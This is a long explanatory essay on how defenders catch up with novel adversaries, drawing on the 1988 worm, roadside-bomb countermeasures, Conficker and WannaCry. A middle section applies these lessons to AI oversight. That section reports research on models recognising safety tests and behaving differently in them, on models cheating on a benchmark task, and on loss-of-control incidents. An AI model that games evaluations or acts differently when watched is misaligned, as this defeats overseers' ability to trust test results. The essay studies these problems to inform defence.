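# How Defenders Learn Against an Unfamiliar Adversary That Has a Head Start, and What It Means for Overseeing AI

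## What is a head start, and what does a defender have to learn?

Organisations that defend against intruders, fraud or disease improve mainly through experience, but they have no experience with a new threat. Researchers in computer security, public health, military history and organisational learning have studied how defenders catch up. The question also matters to people who oversee artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that acts against their wishes may do so in ways they have never seen.

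The Internet worm of November 1988 is a well-documented first encounter. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* describes a self-copying program that reached thousands of machines and disrupted the network for many days. Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers* follows it hour by hour from MIT. Mail logs at Cornell indicate that it was launched at about 5 p.m. on a Wednesday. Some time after 10 p.m., Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab noticed odd processes and took them for "a local runaway program". His group killed them and only later worked out that a virus was coming in by mail. At 5:58 the next morning, Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a fix for the flaw in the mail program. Around 6 p.m., a machine without that flaw, which MIT's staff had thought immune, was found to be attacking others. The worm could also get in through a network service called finger. Bostic posted a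 fix for that at 10:18 p.m., about 29 hours after the launch.

The worm was a novel adversary, meaning an opponent or threat whose methods the defender has not met before. The term includes threats without intentions, such as a new virus, and a threat can be novel to one defender but familiar to another. Britain had fought guerrillas in Malaya and France had fought them in Vietnam, but that experience had little effect on American policy, so Johnson and Madin's *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy* counts the Vietnam War among the novel threats to which the United States failed to adapt.

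Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who train emergency leaders at Harvard, similarly distinguish routine emergencies from crises. LoBianco writes in a profile of their programme that they consider an emergency novel if it is extreme in scale, involves an unprecedented hazard, or combines several emergencies at once. Existing plans and a clear chain of command work well in routine emergencies, while crises call for improvisation and advice from many sources. A defender therefore has to recognise which kind it faces. Health authorities at first mistook COVID-19 for a more familiar kind of outbreak, much as Chesnais mistook the worm for a local fault.

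### Time, knowledge and speed

A head start is the adversary's lead when the defender begins to respond. The worm led in both time and knowledge. Its lead in time was at least five hours, from the launch to Chesnais's first sighting, and arguably two weeks, since the Cornell logs show someone testing the mail attack from 19 October. Its lead in knowledge came from its author, who had studied flaws in widely used software, while the defenders knew nothing about the program until they had taken it apart. The worm also acted faster than the people fighting it, who had to sleep, eat and wait for mail. Chris Hanson of the MIT AI Laboratory saw infected machines trying new connections every one or two seconds.

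The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better detection shortens a lead in time, but it doesn't help a defender who detects the intruder and cannot understand it. Studying the opponent closes a gap in knowledge, though some defences work without such study. Bostic, for example, also advised administrators to rename the compiler on their machines. This stopped the worm whatever route it took, because it had to compile itself on arrival. When an opponent acts in seconds, people can do little in the moment, so the defence has to be automatic or already in place.

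A lead can also grow once the fight has begun. Johnson and Madin point out that the losses at Pearl Harbor kept the United States from engaging Japanese forces in the Pacific for several months, and Japan used those months to take the Philippines, Malaya and Hong Kong.

### The defender's cycle

To learn from an encounter, a defender has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, respond, check the result, retain the lesson and spread it to others who need it. *Organizational learning research* (Argote, 2011) divides organisational learning into three broader steps, which are creating, retaining and transferring knowledge. A defender creates knowledge through the first four of the six steps above. All six steps went wrong somewhere in the 1988 outbreak.

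Defenders can miss an attack when its first signs look ordinary. At about 4 a.m. Richard Basch, a student working on MIT's campus computing project, saw a single error message from a development machine and ignored it because he had coursework to finish. About four hours later he came back to find many copies of it. Defenders can also misdiagnose an attack by stopping at a partial answer, as they did with the mail flaw, or by following a false lead. The MIT group found the address of a Berkeley computer inside the worm and spent part of the night trying to work out what the worm might be sending there. Recorded traffic from infected machines showed that the worm was sending nothing unusual.

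A response can fail because nobody has diagnosed the problem, as when staff at MIT's Statistics Center kept cleaning machines that their neighbours on the same network promptly reinfected. It can also fail because nobody acts on a sound diagnosis, which is the failure Johnson and Madin study. American intelligence agencies had warned about al-Qaeda through the 1990s, and in early 2001 a national commission had recommended a Department of Homeland Security, but the large changes came only after the attacks of September 11. Johnson and Madin blame several causes, including people's lack of alarm at hypothetical dangers, bureaucratic resistance and the few votes that politicians win by preparing for unlikely events. They checked the pattern against seven turning points in US security policy since the Second World War and found, with three partial exceptions, that each followed a disaster the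 country had neither expected nor prepared for. Because a list of turning points leaves out any threat to which the government adapted quietly, the test is stronger evidence that big changes follow disasters than that defenders rarely adapt without one.

It is easy to skip checking a fix once the attack seems to be over. Bostic's first patch for the mail program blocked the worm, but it also opened a new hole that let anyone enter the mode it was supposed to disable by sending an empty command. He posted a correction about five hours later.

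Retaining what a defender learns depends partly on records. The MIT investigators never established where their first infection came from, because the relevant logs had been sent to a computer that was down and the local login record no longer went back far enough. Retention also depends on where the knowledge is kept. Argote argues that an organisation has learned something only when colleagues can still use it after the person who found it has left, so it has to be built into tools, routines or a shared sense of who knows what. Knowledge kept in these forms can still decay.

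The defenders' most damaging failure in 1988 was probably that they didn't spread what they knew. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously posted three steps that would stop the worm, including a repair to the finger service. His message was delayed in a mail relay. Eichin and Rochlis give the delay as 26 hours, but the mail headers they reproduce show the message reaching MIT about 50 hours after he sent it. Ed Wang of Berkeley independently found the finger flaw at around 8 a.m. and reported it in an email that nobody read until the crisis was over. So someone knew the remedy nearly 19 hours before Bostic published his patch, and a working telephone list would have saved more of that time than faster analysis at MIT. No software vendors took part when the agencies and universities involved met in Baltimore the following week, and Eichin and Rochlis doubted that the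 recommendations everyone agreed on would have much effect.

### The one-sided learning curve

Going round the cycle repeatedly ought to make a defender faster. The standard description of that improvement comes from manufacturing. Lapré, in *Inside the Learning Curve*, explains that the logarithm of unit cost falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of units produced rises. With response time in place of cost, the same relation is

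T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here n counts encounters, T(n) is the time the defender needs to respond to the nth, and b sets the rate of learning. Each doubling of n multiplies the response time by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that factor is about 0.80, so each doubling cuts the time by about 20%. A defender who needs 100 hours at the first encounter needs 80 at the second, 64 at the fourth and 51 at the eighth.

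Early repetitions save the most time. The first seven save 49 hours, and the next eight save only 10. If an intruder needs 40 hours to do its damage, a defender on this curve is too late in the first 17 encounters and acts in time in the eighteenth. If the intruder needs only 10 hours, the defender needs more than 1,300 encounters to act in time.

Forgetting further limits how much a defender gains from experience. Lapré notes that scholars have extended the curve to give recent experience more weight than old. If, for example, a fifth of the accumulated experience fades between encounters, the effective number of encounters never exceeds five, and the response time never drops below about 60 hours, however many encounters follow.

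The formula holds only under fairly favorable conditions. The tasks have to resemble one another, or experience with the first seven won't help with the eighth. Feedback has to come promptly, because a defender who never discovers an intrusion learns nothing from it. The opponent also has to stay the same. A factory's product doesn't adapt to how it is made, but many adversaries learn too, and their learning can cancel the defender's. The curve includes only the defender's learning.

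### Where the experience comes from

Few defenders can withstand 17 failures of their own. They can add encounters from other people's experience or from simulation, but they learn more from some kinds of encounter than from others.

A defender learns the most per event from its own encounters. Argote cites a finding by Gino and colleagues that groups with direct experience of a task went on to produce more creative work than groups with second-hand experience. But the defender suffers damage in the encounters it learns from, and it may face a rare threat only once.

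Other people's encounters with an adversary are more numerous than a defender's own and do the defender less harm, but their lessons arrive late and may not apply. In *The Rate of Learning in Threat Detection*, Heimann and Wheeler argue that shared attack signatures, the traces by which security software recognises a known threat, exist only because somebody has already suffered the attack. They add that defenders who publish their methods also inform their adversaries. Both are executives at security firms who recommend applying machine learning to the defender's own network instead, but they understate the value of sharing. In 1988, a shared message would have closed the finger flaw if it had been delivered promptly. Findings from ordinary companies are more mixed. One study in Argote's review found that documents from a company's knowledge system generally helped, most of all where staff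 had no other source and the products did not date quickly. Another found that such documents harmed performance, most of all for experienced teams in competitive settings. Defenders facing a novel adversary also have few other sources, but their knowledge may date quickly.

A defender can run simulated encounters before any damage is done, and as often as it likes. But the simulated opponent may differ from the real one, and building a faithful copy takes knowledge the defender may not yet have. The MIT group set up an isolated network to watch the worm run, but could not infect their target machine until they had decompiled enough of the program to know how to start it. Even the real opponent may act differently in a practice session. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI models handled warnings and restrictions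 in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A practice session can therefore make an opponent look worse than it is, as well as better.

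### The overseers of AI

The people who check and correct AI systems are the developers' safety staff, outside evaluators such as METR and Irregular, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and regulators. Much of their work depends on the developers' consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It described risk management as still largely voluntary, and found only a few regulatory regimes starting to make it a legal requirement.

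A misaligned AI system, one that pursues ends its overseers do not want, could have all three kinds of head start. AI agents act quickly and on their own, which leaves people less time to intervene. A system that behaves well in tests may already be widely used by the time problems appear. The lead in knowledge is the most unusual, because developers train these systems on internet text that includes research on how to test and control them.

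In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured one effect of such text. They trained small language models from scratch and asked them to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. Models trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. That fell to 31% when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, and to 9% when they instead added many stories of AI behaving well. The experiment shows that training on text about AI shifts a model's inclinations, but not that a model uses what it has read to get past its overseers.

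That further worry predates the experiment. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposed keeping safety research out of the initial training text, checking the resulting model, and teaching it the subject only if it proved safe. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes withholding only the details of particular tests and oversight methods, and points to recent models that reason about how training will change them. Cam concedes that the case for this relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

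There is better evidence that models recognise tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that they now often do, which makes test results less trustworthy. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during safety audits and found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An overseer would need that information to correct for the effect.

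Overseers have met few systems of this kind. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that current models lacked the capabilities to escape human control altogether, and the AI break-ins that *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) catalogues came to light later in the year. The systems also change, so what overseers learn about one model may not hold for the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% of runs instead of 57%, while its successor, Fable 5.2, dropped from 34% to 7%. Four days earlier, peralice had written that models often do not stop cheating when a test is obvious. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days'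 work on one artificial task.

People overseeing an AI also have some advantages in knowledge. A developer can rerun a model through the same situation many times, and Anthropic's investigators could read signs of a model's internal state, while the MIT group had to reconstruct the worm's logic from a captured copy.

People who misuse AI are a separate problem from misaligned AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies criminal and hostile uses as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. A criminal who uses a model to write malware is a human adversary with a new tool, and police and security firms have long experience with human criminals. A misaligned model chooses the harmful action itself, possibly when everyone who instructed it meant well. A company that finds an AI agent inside its network may not be able to tell from the intrusion alone whether somebody sent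 it. Blocking a user's account may end an attack by a person, but if the model chose to attack, the developer has to find out why, and whether other copies are doing the same.

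## Why can defenders learn a great deal and still not gain ground?

The one-sided learning curve leaves out an opponent who also learns, and the US-led coalition faced such opponents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The insurgents' most damaging weapon was the improvised explosive device (IED), a home-made bomb they usually hid in or beside a road. *How the IED Won*, a War on the Rocks article by a US Navy bomb-disposal officer, attributes 60% of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan to IEDs, more than 3,500 in all. In 2006 the Pentagon set up the Joint IED Defeat Organization to counter them.

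The agency's countermeasures often worked at first. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) describes one exchange from 2006 and 2007. A simple pressure-plate bomb explodes when a vehicle rolls over the plate, so coalition troops began pushing a roller ahead of the vehicle to set the bomb off early. Insurgents then buried the explosive some distance from the plate, so it went off under the vehicle when the roller reached the plate. When the coalition brought in many metal detectors, the Taliban built bombs with little or no metal, and in 2010 the coalition deployed ground-penetrating radar to find those. The agency also spent $2.3 billion on jammers against bombs triggered by two-way radios and garage-door openers, and insurgents switched to other triggers.

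### The Red Queen model

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. Biologists borrowed the image for species that evolve against each other. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, applied it to insurgency, with one change: their two runners do not stay level. (Neil Johnson is a physicist, and not the Johnson who wrote with Madin on security strategy.)

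They took each province separately and listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier. To the intervals between those days they fitted the learning-curve formula, this time for the attacker:

τ(n) = τ(1) × n^(−b)

Here τ(n) is the nth interval between fatal days, and b again sets the rate of improvement. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth is 50 days, the 25th is 20 days and the 100th is 10.

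Johnson and colleagues explain the value 0.5 by treating the insurgents' lead over the military as a random walk. Each fatal day is one step, and a coin toss determines whether the lead grows or shrinks by one unit. Every toss adds the same amount to the variance of the lead, so after n tosses the variance is proportional to n, and the typical size of the lead is proportional to the square root of n. They then assume that the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead. The interval between fatal days is the inverse of that rate, so it shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5).

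The value of b depends on how the insurgents' lead grows. If they gain at every step, their lead grows in proportion to n and b is 1. If the military quickly cancels each gain, the lead stays near zero, b is close to 0 and the intervals stop shrinking. The coin-toss case lies between these. In that case, an army can match its opponent's rate of improvement on average and still fall behind in many places, because random gains and losses seldom cancel exactly. The walk should favour the military in about half of the provinces, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is why only 9 of Iraq's 18 provinces had enough fatal days from IEDs to plot. This is weak evidence for the coin-toss model, since a province can have few fatal days for many other reasons.

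The values of b did scatter around 0.5, but this was a weak test of a model that allows any value from zero upwards. More surprisingly, b was related to the starting interval, τ(1). Across the Afghan provinces, the points lay close to the line b = 0.91 × log τ(1) − 1.25 (base-10 logarithms, R² = 0.9). Provinces where fatal days were rare at first escalated fastest. Johnson and colleagues argue that the points would have scattered at random if the provinces had been independent, and infer that insurgents were copying successful tactics from one another.

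That inference overlooks how the numbers arise. On logarithmic scales the curve is a straight line, and both b and τ(1) come from fitting that line to the same data. A least-squares line always passes through the average point, which means that

log τ(1) = (average of log τ) + b × (average of log n)

Any chance error that makes the line steeper therefore also raises the fitted starting interval. Provinces with the same two averages would fall exactly on a straight line even if their values of b were pure noise. This identity gives the published line for a province with about 30 fatal days and a typical interval of 24 days, which is plausible for a moderately violent province. The real provinces differed in both averages, so the identity probably accounts for only part of the correlation.

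*Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (Johnson, 2011) refutes a different objection, that the line appears only because the records cannot show gaps shorter than a day. Johnson shows that 14 of the 16 provinces had at most two one-day gaps, and that four provinces with none still lie well apart along the line. When he shortened Kandahar's record from 132 intervals to as few as 24, its point moved back and forth along the line. He presents this as a sign of robustness, but linked errors in b and τ(1) could produce the same movement.

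Forecasting is a better test. For each province, Johnson and colleagues fitted the line without that province's data, then predicted all its later fatal days from the first observed interval alone. The forecasts they plot, for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah, match the record fairly well for years ahead, and even their worst forecast had the right order of magnitude. So the first interval gives some information about what follows, though a several-fold error would make the forecast less useful to a commander.

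Even an accurate curve would not show that the insurgents had learned anything. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) found a similar acceleration across 910 groups worldwide. The median time between attacks fell from 124 days after a group's first attack to 35 days by its twelfth and 21 days by its twenty-fifth. Clauset and Gleditsch attribute this to recruitment. An attack attracts new members, who form new cells. The cells plan attacks in parallel, so the group attacks more often even though each cell takes as long as before. In their simulation, growth alone makes the gap shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of attacks so far, and the exponent they estimated from the real data was also about 1.

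Johnson replies that the Red Queen model never depended on learning, because it counts anything that changes the insurgents' lead, including recruitment. He adds that nobody has reliable figures for insurgent numbers in each province. This defends the model, but it also means that the model describes the pace of a conflict without explaining it. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson, 2014), a related study of US drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, shows the difficulty. It reports that the strikes first sped up sharply and then slowed down, although the people under attack had no air defences. The paper attributes the slowdown mainly to constraints on the American side, and notes that it followed the closure of a main drone base in 2011.

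Fatal days are also a narrow measure. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) points out that the data included about 440 fatal IED attacks in Afghanistan, where troops had recorded at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or that they found first. Fatal attacks were therefore about 2% of the recorded bombs, and the figure for Iraq was 1.4%. A count of deaths cannot distinguish a bomb that failed because of better armour from a bomb that nobody planted, so records of the bombs that failed are needed to tell whether the countermeasures were working.

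### When each side learns from the other

Trebbi and colleagues had such records, and a model in which learning appears explicitly. Each side has a stock of capability, A for the attacker and D for the defender. In each round, the stocks change as follows:

A(t) = α × A(t−1) + γ × D(t−1) + attacker's investment

D(t) = α × D(t−1) + ρ × A(t−1) + defender's investment

The carry-over α is the share of last round's capability that remains useful. The terms with γ and ρ represent learning from the opponent. An insurgent who watches a new vehicle in use can look for its weak points, so a larger defence also gives the attacker more to learn from. The attacker's chance of success in a round is A / (A + D).

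In a simple example, the attacker invests 1 every round and the defender invests 4. The carry-over is 0.5, the attacker's learning rate γ is 0.3 and the defender's learning rate ρ is 0.1. Both start from nothing, so the attacker's success rate in the first round is 20%. In the second round the attacker's stock is 0.5 + 1.2 + 1 = 2.7 and the defender's is 2 + 0.1 + 4 = 6.1, which raises the attacker's success rate to 31%. The stocks eventually settle at about 7.7 and 9.5, and the success rate at about 45%. If neither side learned, the rate would stay at 20%.

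The defender in this example more than doubles its capability and does worse than when it started. In the long run the attacker gains nearly three times as much per round from watching the defence as from its own investment. Changing one number at a time shows what helps:

| Version of the example | Attacker's long-run success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither side learns | 20% |
| Both sides learn | 45% |
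| Both learn, and the defender doubles its investment | 41% |
| Both learn, and the defender stops investing | 83% |
| Both learn, but the attacker's learning rate falls to 0.1 | 30% |

Extra spending achieves little here because the attacker learns from much of it. With these learning rates, no level of spending brings the attacker's long-run success rate below 37.5%, though stopping altogether would be far worse.

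Trebbi and colleagues let investments vary and solve for the best ones in a two-round game, where each side divides a limited budget between the rounds and anticipates what the other will do. A player may then hold back some of its budget in the first round to avoid teaching its opponent. They prove that the attacker's success rate stays constant only if ρ/γ equals the square of the ratio of the defender's budget to the attacker's. If the defender's budget is 4 times the attacker's, the defender would have to learn 16 times as readily as the attacker to keep that rate constant.

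This condition is implausible for Afghanistan. The gap in spending was far wider than 4 to 1, so a constant rate would imply that insurgents learned almost nothing from each unit of defence they saw. The histories of rollers and metal detectors suggest they learned much more than that. The general idea that learning can cancel the effect of spending is more convincing than this particular equilibrium.

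### The record in Afghanistan

Trebbi and colleagues tested the idea on declassified US military records of 94,679 bomb-related events in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. A bomb exploded in 36,681 of them (about 39%), troops found and cleared a planted bomb in 43,420, and they found bombs or materials in storage in 14,578. Over the same years, the United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on research and development against IEDs, plus $50 billion on bomb-resistant vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan.

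The detonation rate did not fall. It showed no significant trend in one statistical model and a small rise in another, equivalent to going from 37% to 40% over eight years. Among bombs that exploded under coalition troops, the share that killed or wounded someone stayed around 30%. The overall casualty rate per explosion rose, but mostly because Afghan forces, many of them in ordinary pickup trucks, took over from coalition troops in armoured vehicles.

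The countermeasures may have helped even though the detonation rate stayed constant. The rate would have stayed constant if the equipment did nothing, but also if it worked and the insurgents kept finding ways round it. In the second case, the rate would have climbed without the spending. Canadian troops' Nyala armoured vehicles, for example, resisted single anti-tank mines until the Taliban began stacking mines together, which suggests that the armour worked for a time. But Trebbi and colleagues had no usable data on when and where the coalition deployed each countermeasure, and they acknowledge that they infer the insurgents' learning indirectly.

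A revised version of *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) makes a rough comparison between the coalition and the Afghan police, whose equipment changed little and whose casualty rate rose. If the coalition's rate had risen as fast, insurgents would have carried out 849 more bombings that caused casualties. Spending was at least $80 billion, or more than $90 million for each such bombing prevented. Trebbi and colleagues estimate that preventing those deaths and injuries was worth 10% to 15% of the money, and call these figures conjectures. Police work may have become more dangerous for other reasons, which would exaggerate the benefit. But if the $80 billion includes vehicles sent to Iraq, the calculation leaves out whatever they achieved there. The defence may therefore have prevented many casualties and still have been poor value, as in the example where doubling the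 defender's investment barely helps.

### The record in Iraq

The defenders did better in Iraq. War on the Rocks reports that insurgents there needed five bomb attacks to cause one casualty early in the war and 20 later on. In Afghanistan the number fell until 2010, from 14 to 11. War on the Rocks also reports that in both countries the share of bombs that troops found and cleared rose from 40% in the first months of the war to 60% by the end of 2011.

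That rise may be compatible with the flat detonation rate in Afghanistan, although the two appear to conflict. The records that Trebbi and colleagues used begin in 2006, more than four years into the war, and troops found about 61% of the recorded devices before they exploded. Much of the improvement may have come before 2006, while the coalition was still setting up its systems for tracking and sharing information about bombs. A defender facing a new adversary might then expect to gain quickly at first, then have to keep adapting for a long time to hold those gains.

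Better equipment was not the main reason that bombings fell in Iraq. Attacks dropped steeply from June 2007, after the United States had increased its troop numbers in the "surge" and as Sunni tribesmen were starting to work with American forces against the insurgents. Johnson and colleagues found that the intervals between fatal days lengthened from around that time. Armour and jammers reduced the harm each bomb did, but it was the political change that left fewer people willing to plant them. Because the surge and the change of sides happened together, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

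### How a defender can gain

One way to gain ground is to learn faster than the opponent can copy or counter. The war in Ukraine suggests how hard this is against a capable state. In *Adaptation War*, Ryan, a retired Australian major general, reports that Ukrainian forces often innovate first but that Russian forces have become fast followers, spreading lessons through their army and industry with increasing speed. He cites Ukraine's deployment of tens of thousands of interceptors against Russia's Shahed attack drones in 2025 as evidence that drone and counter-drone adaptation is accelerating. He relies partly on interviews with senior Ukrainian personnel and does not say how long each step took. If he is right about the speed, a new measure helps only if an army can field it widely before the other side responds.

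Concealment slows the attacker's learning, because an opponent cannot learn from a measure it does not notice or understand. In the worked example, cutting the attacker's learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers its success rate more than four times as much as doubling the defender's investment does. But Trebbi and colleagues note that armies struggle to hide their technology. Insurgents can see a roller or an armoured vehicle from the roadside, and they learn something about the defence from each bomb that fails.

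Some measures are easier to hide. *Counter-IED Analysis*, by the American research organisation CNA, describes an evaluation of a secret tactic against roadside bombs in Iraq. The tactic was expensive and at risk of cancellation. In 2004 a Marine officer gave CNA analyst Ed Michlovich four months of detonation times, covering periods with and without the tactic. Michlovich removed the periods when it was in use and had a computer fill the gaps by resampling from the remaining data. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times. The simulated number of explosions repeatedly exceeded the real one, suggesting that the tactic prevented some explosions, and commanders later tripled its scope. The comparison assumes that the periods were otherwise alike, and four months is too short to show that secrecy kept the tactic effective. According to CNA, insurgents repeatedly adapted to other measures.

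Heimann and Wheeler warn that published defences inform adversaries. That warning applies here, but secrecy also slows the defender's own learning. Trebbi and colleagues tried for more than two years to get data on the coalition's countermeasures declassified and failed, so they cannot say which ones worked. A defender that hides a measure from its opponent still needs some people with access to the results who can check whether it is working.

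Information from local people may be both useful and hard for an attacker to study. A bomb-maker can test a device against a metal detector, but cannot easily find out which neighbour reported it. In Panjwai, a district of Kandahar province, troops combined new technology with foot patrols, development aid and regular contact with residents. The detonation rate there fell by about three percentage points a year, although the bombs that exploded were as harmful as before. Trebbi and colleagues credit the combined approach, but Panjwai is only one district, and they do not separate the effect of the patrols from that of the equipment.

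Defenders' other option is to make adaptation expensive. The coalition mostly failed to do this because its opponents could counter expensive equipment with cheap changes. War on the Rocks contrasts a $265 bomb with the $525,000 armoured vehicle it could disable. At that price, forcing insurgents in Iraq to use 20 bombs per casualty instead of five raised the cost of bombs per casualty from about $1,300 to $5,300, which was still little compared with the price of the defence.

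Skilled people are harder to replace than triggers, because an insurgent group can buy a different kind of radio trigger but has to train a new bomb-maker. In Afghanistan, bombs were less effective each winter, when nearly all full-time fighters withdrew to Pakistan. Trebbi and colleagues suggest that the best bomb-makers and the specialists who placed the devices left with them. During the surge in Iraq, the Joint IED Defeat Organization put more effort into tracing the networks behind the bombs, combining biometric traces on the devices with other intelligence. This work supported operations that killed or captured 691 people over 18 months whom the military classed as high-value terrorists. Nobody has isolated the effect of those operations from that of the rest of the surge.

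## How do defenders catch up with new malware and new kinds of fraud?

Once one engineer has written a software fix, other defenders can copy it with almost no effort, an advantage that armies facing roadside bombs lacked. But a fix protects only the machines whose owners install it. The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, began by infecting Windows computers whose owners had not installed a patch released four weeks earlier.

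### The Conficker worm

Microsoft had released the patch on 23 October, ahead of its monthly schedule, because attackers were already using the flaw. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the defenders, reports that the worm still spread quickly. For most of 20 November, monitoring equipment at the research institute SRI International detected about 3,000 infected computers an hour, hardly more than the usual background of older malware. By nine the next morning, it was detecting 115,000 an hour.

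Conficker made each machine it infected part of a botnet, a network of infected computers that take orders from one controller. Earlier botnets fetched their orders from a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. Machines infected with Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 addresses each day and tried them all. Conficker's author needed to own only one of the 250 to send new orders, so defenders had to block every one. Researchers soon worked out the calculation and could predict the lists, but they could not take over the botnet because the author had protected its orders with encryption.

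SRI estimated that the worm had infected between 1 and 1.5 million machines by late December. On 29 December the author released a second version, B, which also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords and switched off common antivirus programs. The first version had relied on a location file from an outside website. Defenders had cut off access to that file, so version B carried its own copy.

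Until late January the defenders worked mostly separately, and some registered addresses one at a time at their own expense. A similar effort against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, had collapsed after about two weeks because the security firm FireEye could not keep paying for it. This time Microsoft approached Neustar, the company that runs addresses ending in .biz, and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, agreed to waive its fees. The main participants met on 3 and 4 February at a conference in Atlanta on a related subject. On 12 February, almost twelve weeks after the first infections, they announced the Conficker Working Group. By then they held every address on the lists for the next ten days.

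The author responded four days later with a version that could receive updates without using the addresses. Version C followed in late February. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 country domains, such as .in and .hn, and infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another. SRI published a first analysis by 8 March, which left the group about three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate. Most did, and on 1 April the group blocked all the addresses and nothing happened.

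Each machine running version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses a day, so overlooking one address would have exposed about 1% of those machines, while overlooking one of the original 250 could expose every machine running the older versions. In March the group overlooked a few of the older addresses through human error, and nearly a million machines upgraded to version C. Some members suspected that the author had made the list so long to exhaust them, and that the direct link between machines was the real threat. On 7 April the author released another version that used that link to install spam software and a fake antivirus program.

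That was the last known move in the contest. Nobody has publicly identified the author, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft. A year after the outbreak, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried the older versions, and members of the group called the clean-up an "absolute failure". They had hoped to contain the botnet while owners patched their machines, but one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers remained unpatched in January 2009, and many people running counterfeit copies of Windows could not easily update.

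The group did better at stopping the botnet's author from using it, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to the group. Most of the people who called the effort a success had taken part in it, and The Rendon Group notes that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Some of what the defenders learned outlasted the emergency. ICANN turned its improvised fee waiver into a formal procedure and began identifying a security contact for each national registry. ICANN (2010) describes a containment effort of nearly a year. By the end, several volunteers were burnt out and some registries had said they would stop blocking addresses for version C.

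### When defenders know and do not act

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, struck on 12 May 2017. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Public Finance's *NHS ‘did not heed warnings’ before WannaCry ransomeware attack* (2017) reports that in England it affected at least 34% of the trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, and almost 600 family doctors' practices. A security researcher activated a kill switch that evening, so the attack ended quickly more because of a weakness in the worm's design than because of anything the hospitals had learned.

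Owners could have patched their machines before either worm arrived. The two cases differ in how much the defenders still had to find out. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* (2017) reports that before WannaCry, the NHS's technology agency sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 to patch the relevant flaws, and that the government had written to trusts about replacing outdated systems as early as 2014. The National Audit Office found that the health department had received a warning about cyber attacks a year in advance. The audit office's head, quoted in the ICO's *NHS cyber attack*, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security practice could have prevented.

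More research would have done little for those hospitals, which needed someone to install the patch and retire old machines. The Conficker group also had to deal with unpatched computers, but fast analysis was essential to its work because it did not know its opponent's purpose or what the next version would be. Several members said that if decoding version C had taken six months, it would have been far too late.

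### Dwell times and the race to exploit

Dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and its detection, is the closest thing to a long-running measure of how fast defenders notice attacks. The security firm Mandiant, now part of Google, publishes the median for the break-ins it investigates. According to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 24 in 2020 and 10 in 2023. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that it has since risen, to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

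The long fall in median dwell time exaggerates how much defenders improved. A gang that demands a ransom ends its own dwell time by announcing itself, so growth in extortion lowers the median even if nobody gets better at detection. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, and the median for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes much of the recent rise to intruders who hide in routers and similar equipment that standard security tools do not monitor. Kutscher describes malware of this kind, BRICKSTORM, that went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some networks. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the malware they have lost the record of how it got in, much as MIT's investigators lost the trail of their first infection in 1988. However, organisations detected the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in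 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% a year earlier.

Attackers have become quicker. In 2022, a criminal who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. In 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first intruder often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A security team that treats the first alert as minor no longer has hours to reconsider.

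Attackers also exploit flaws sooner after disclosure, though the size of the change depends on the measure:

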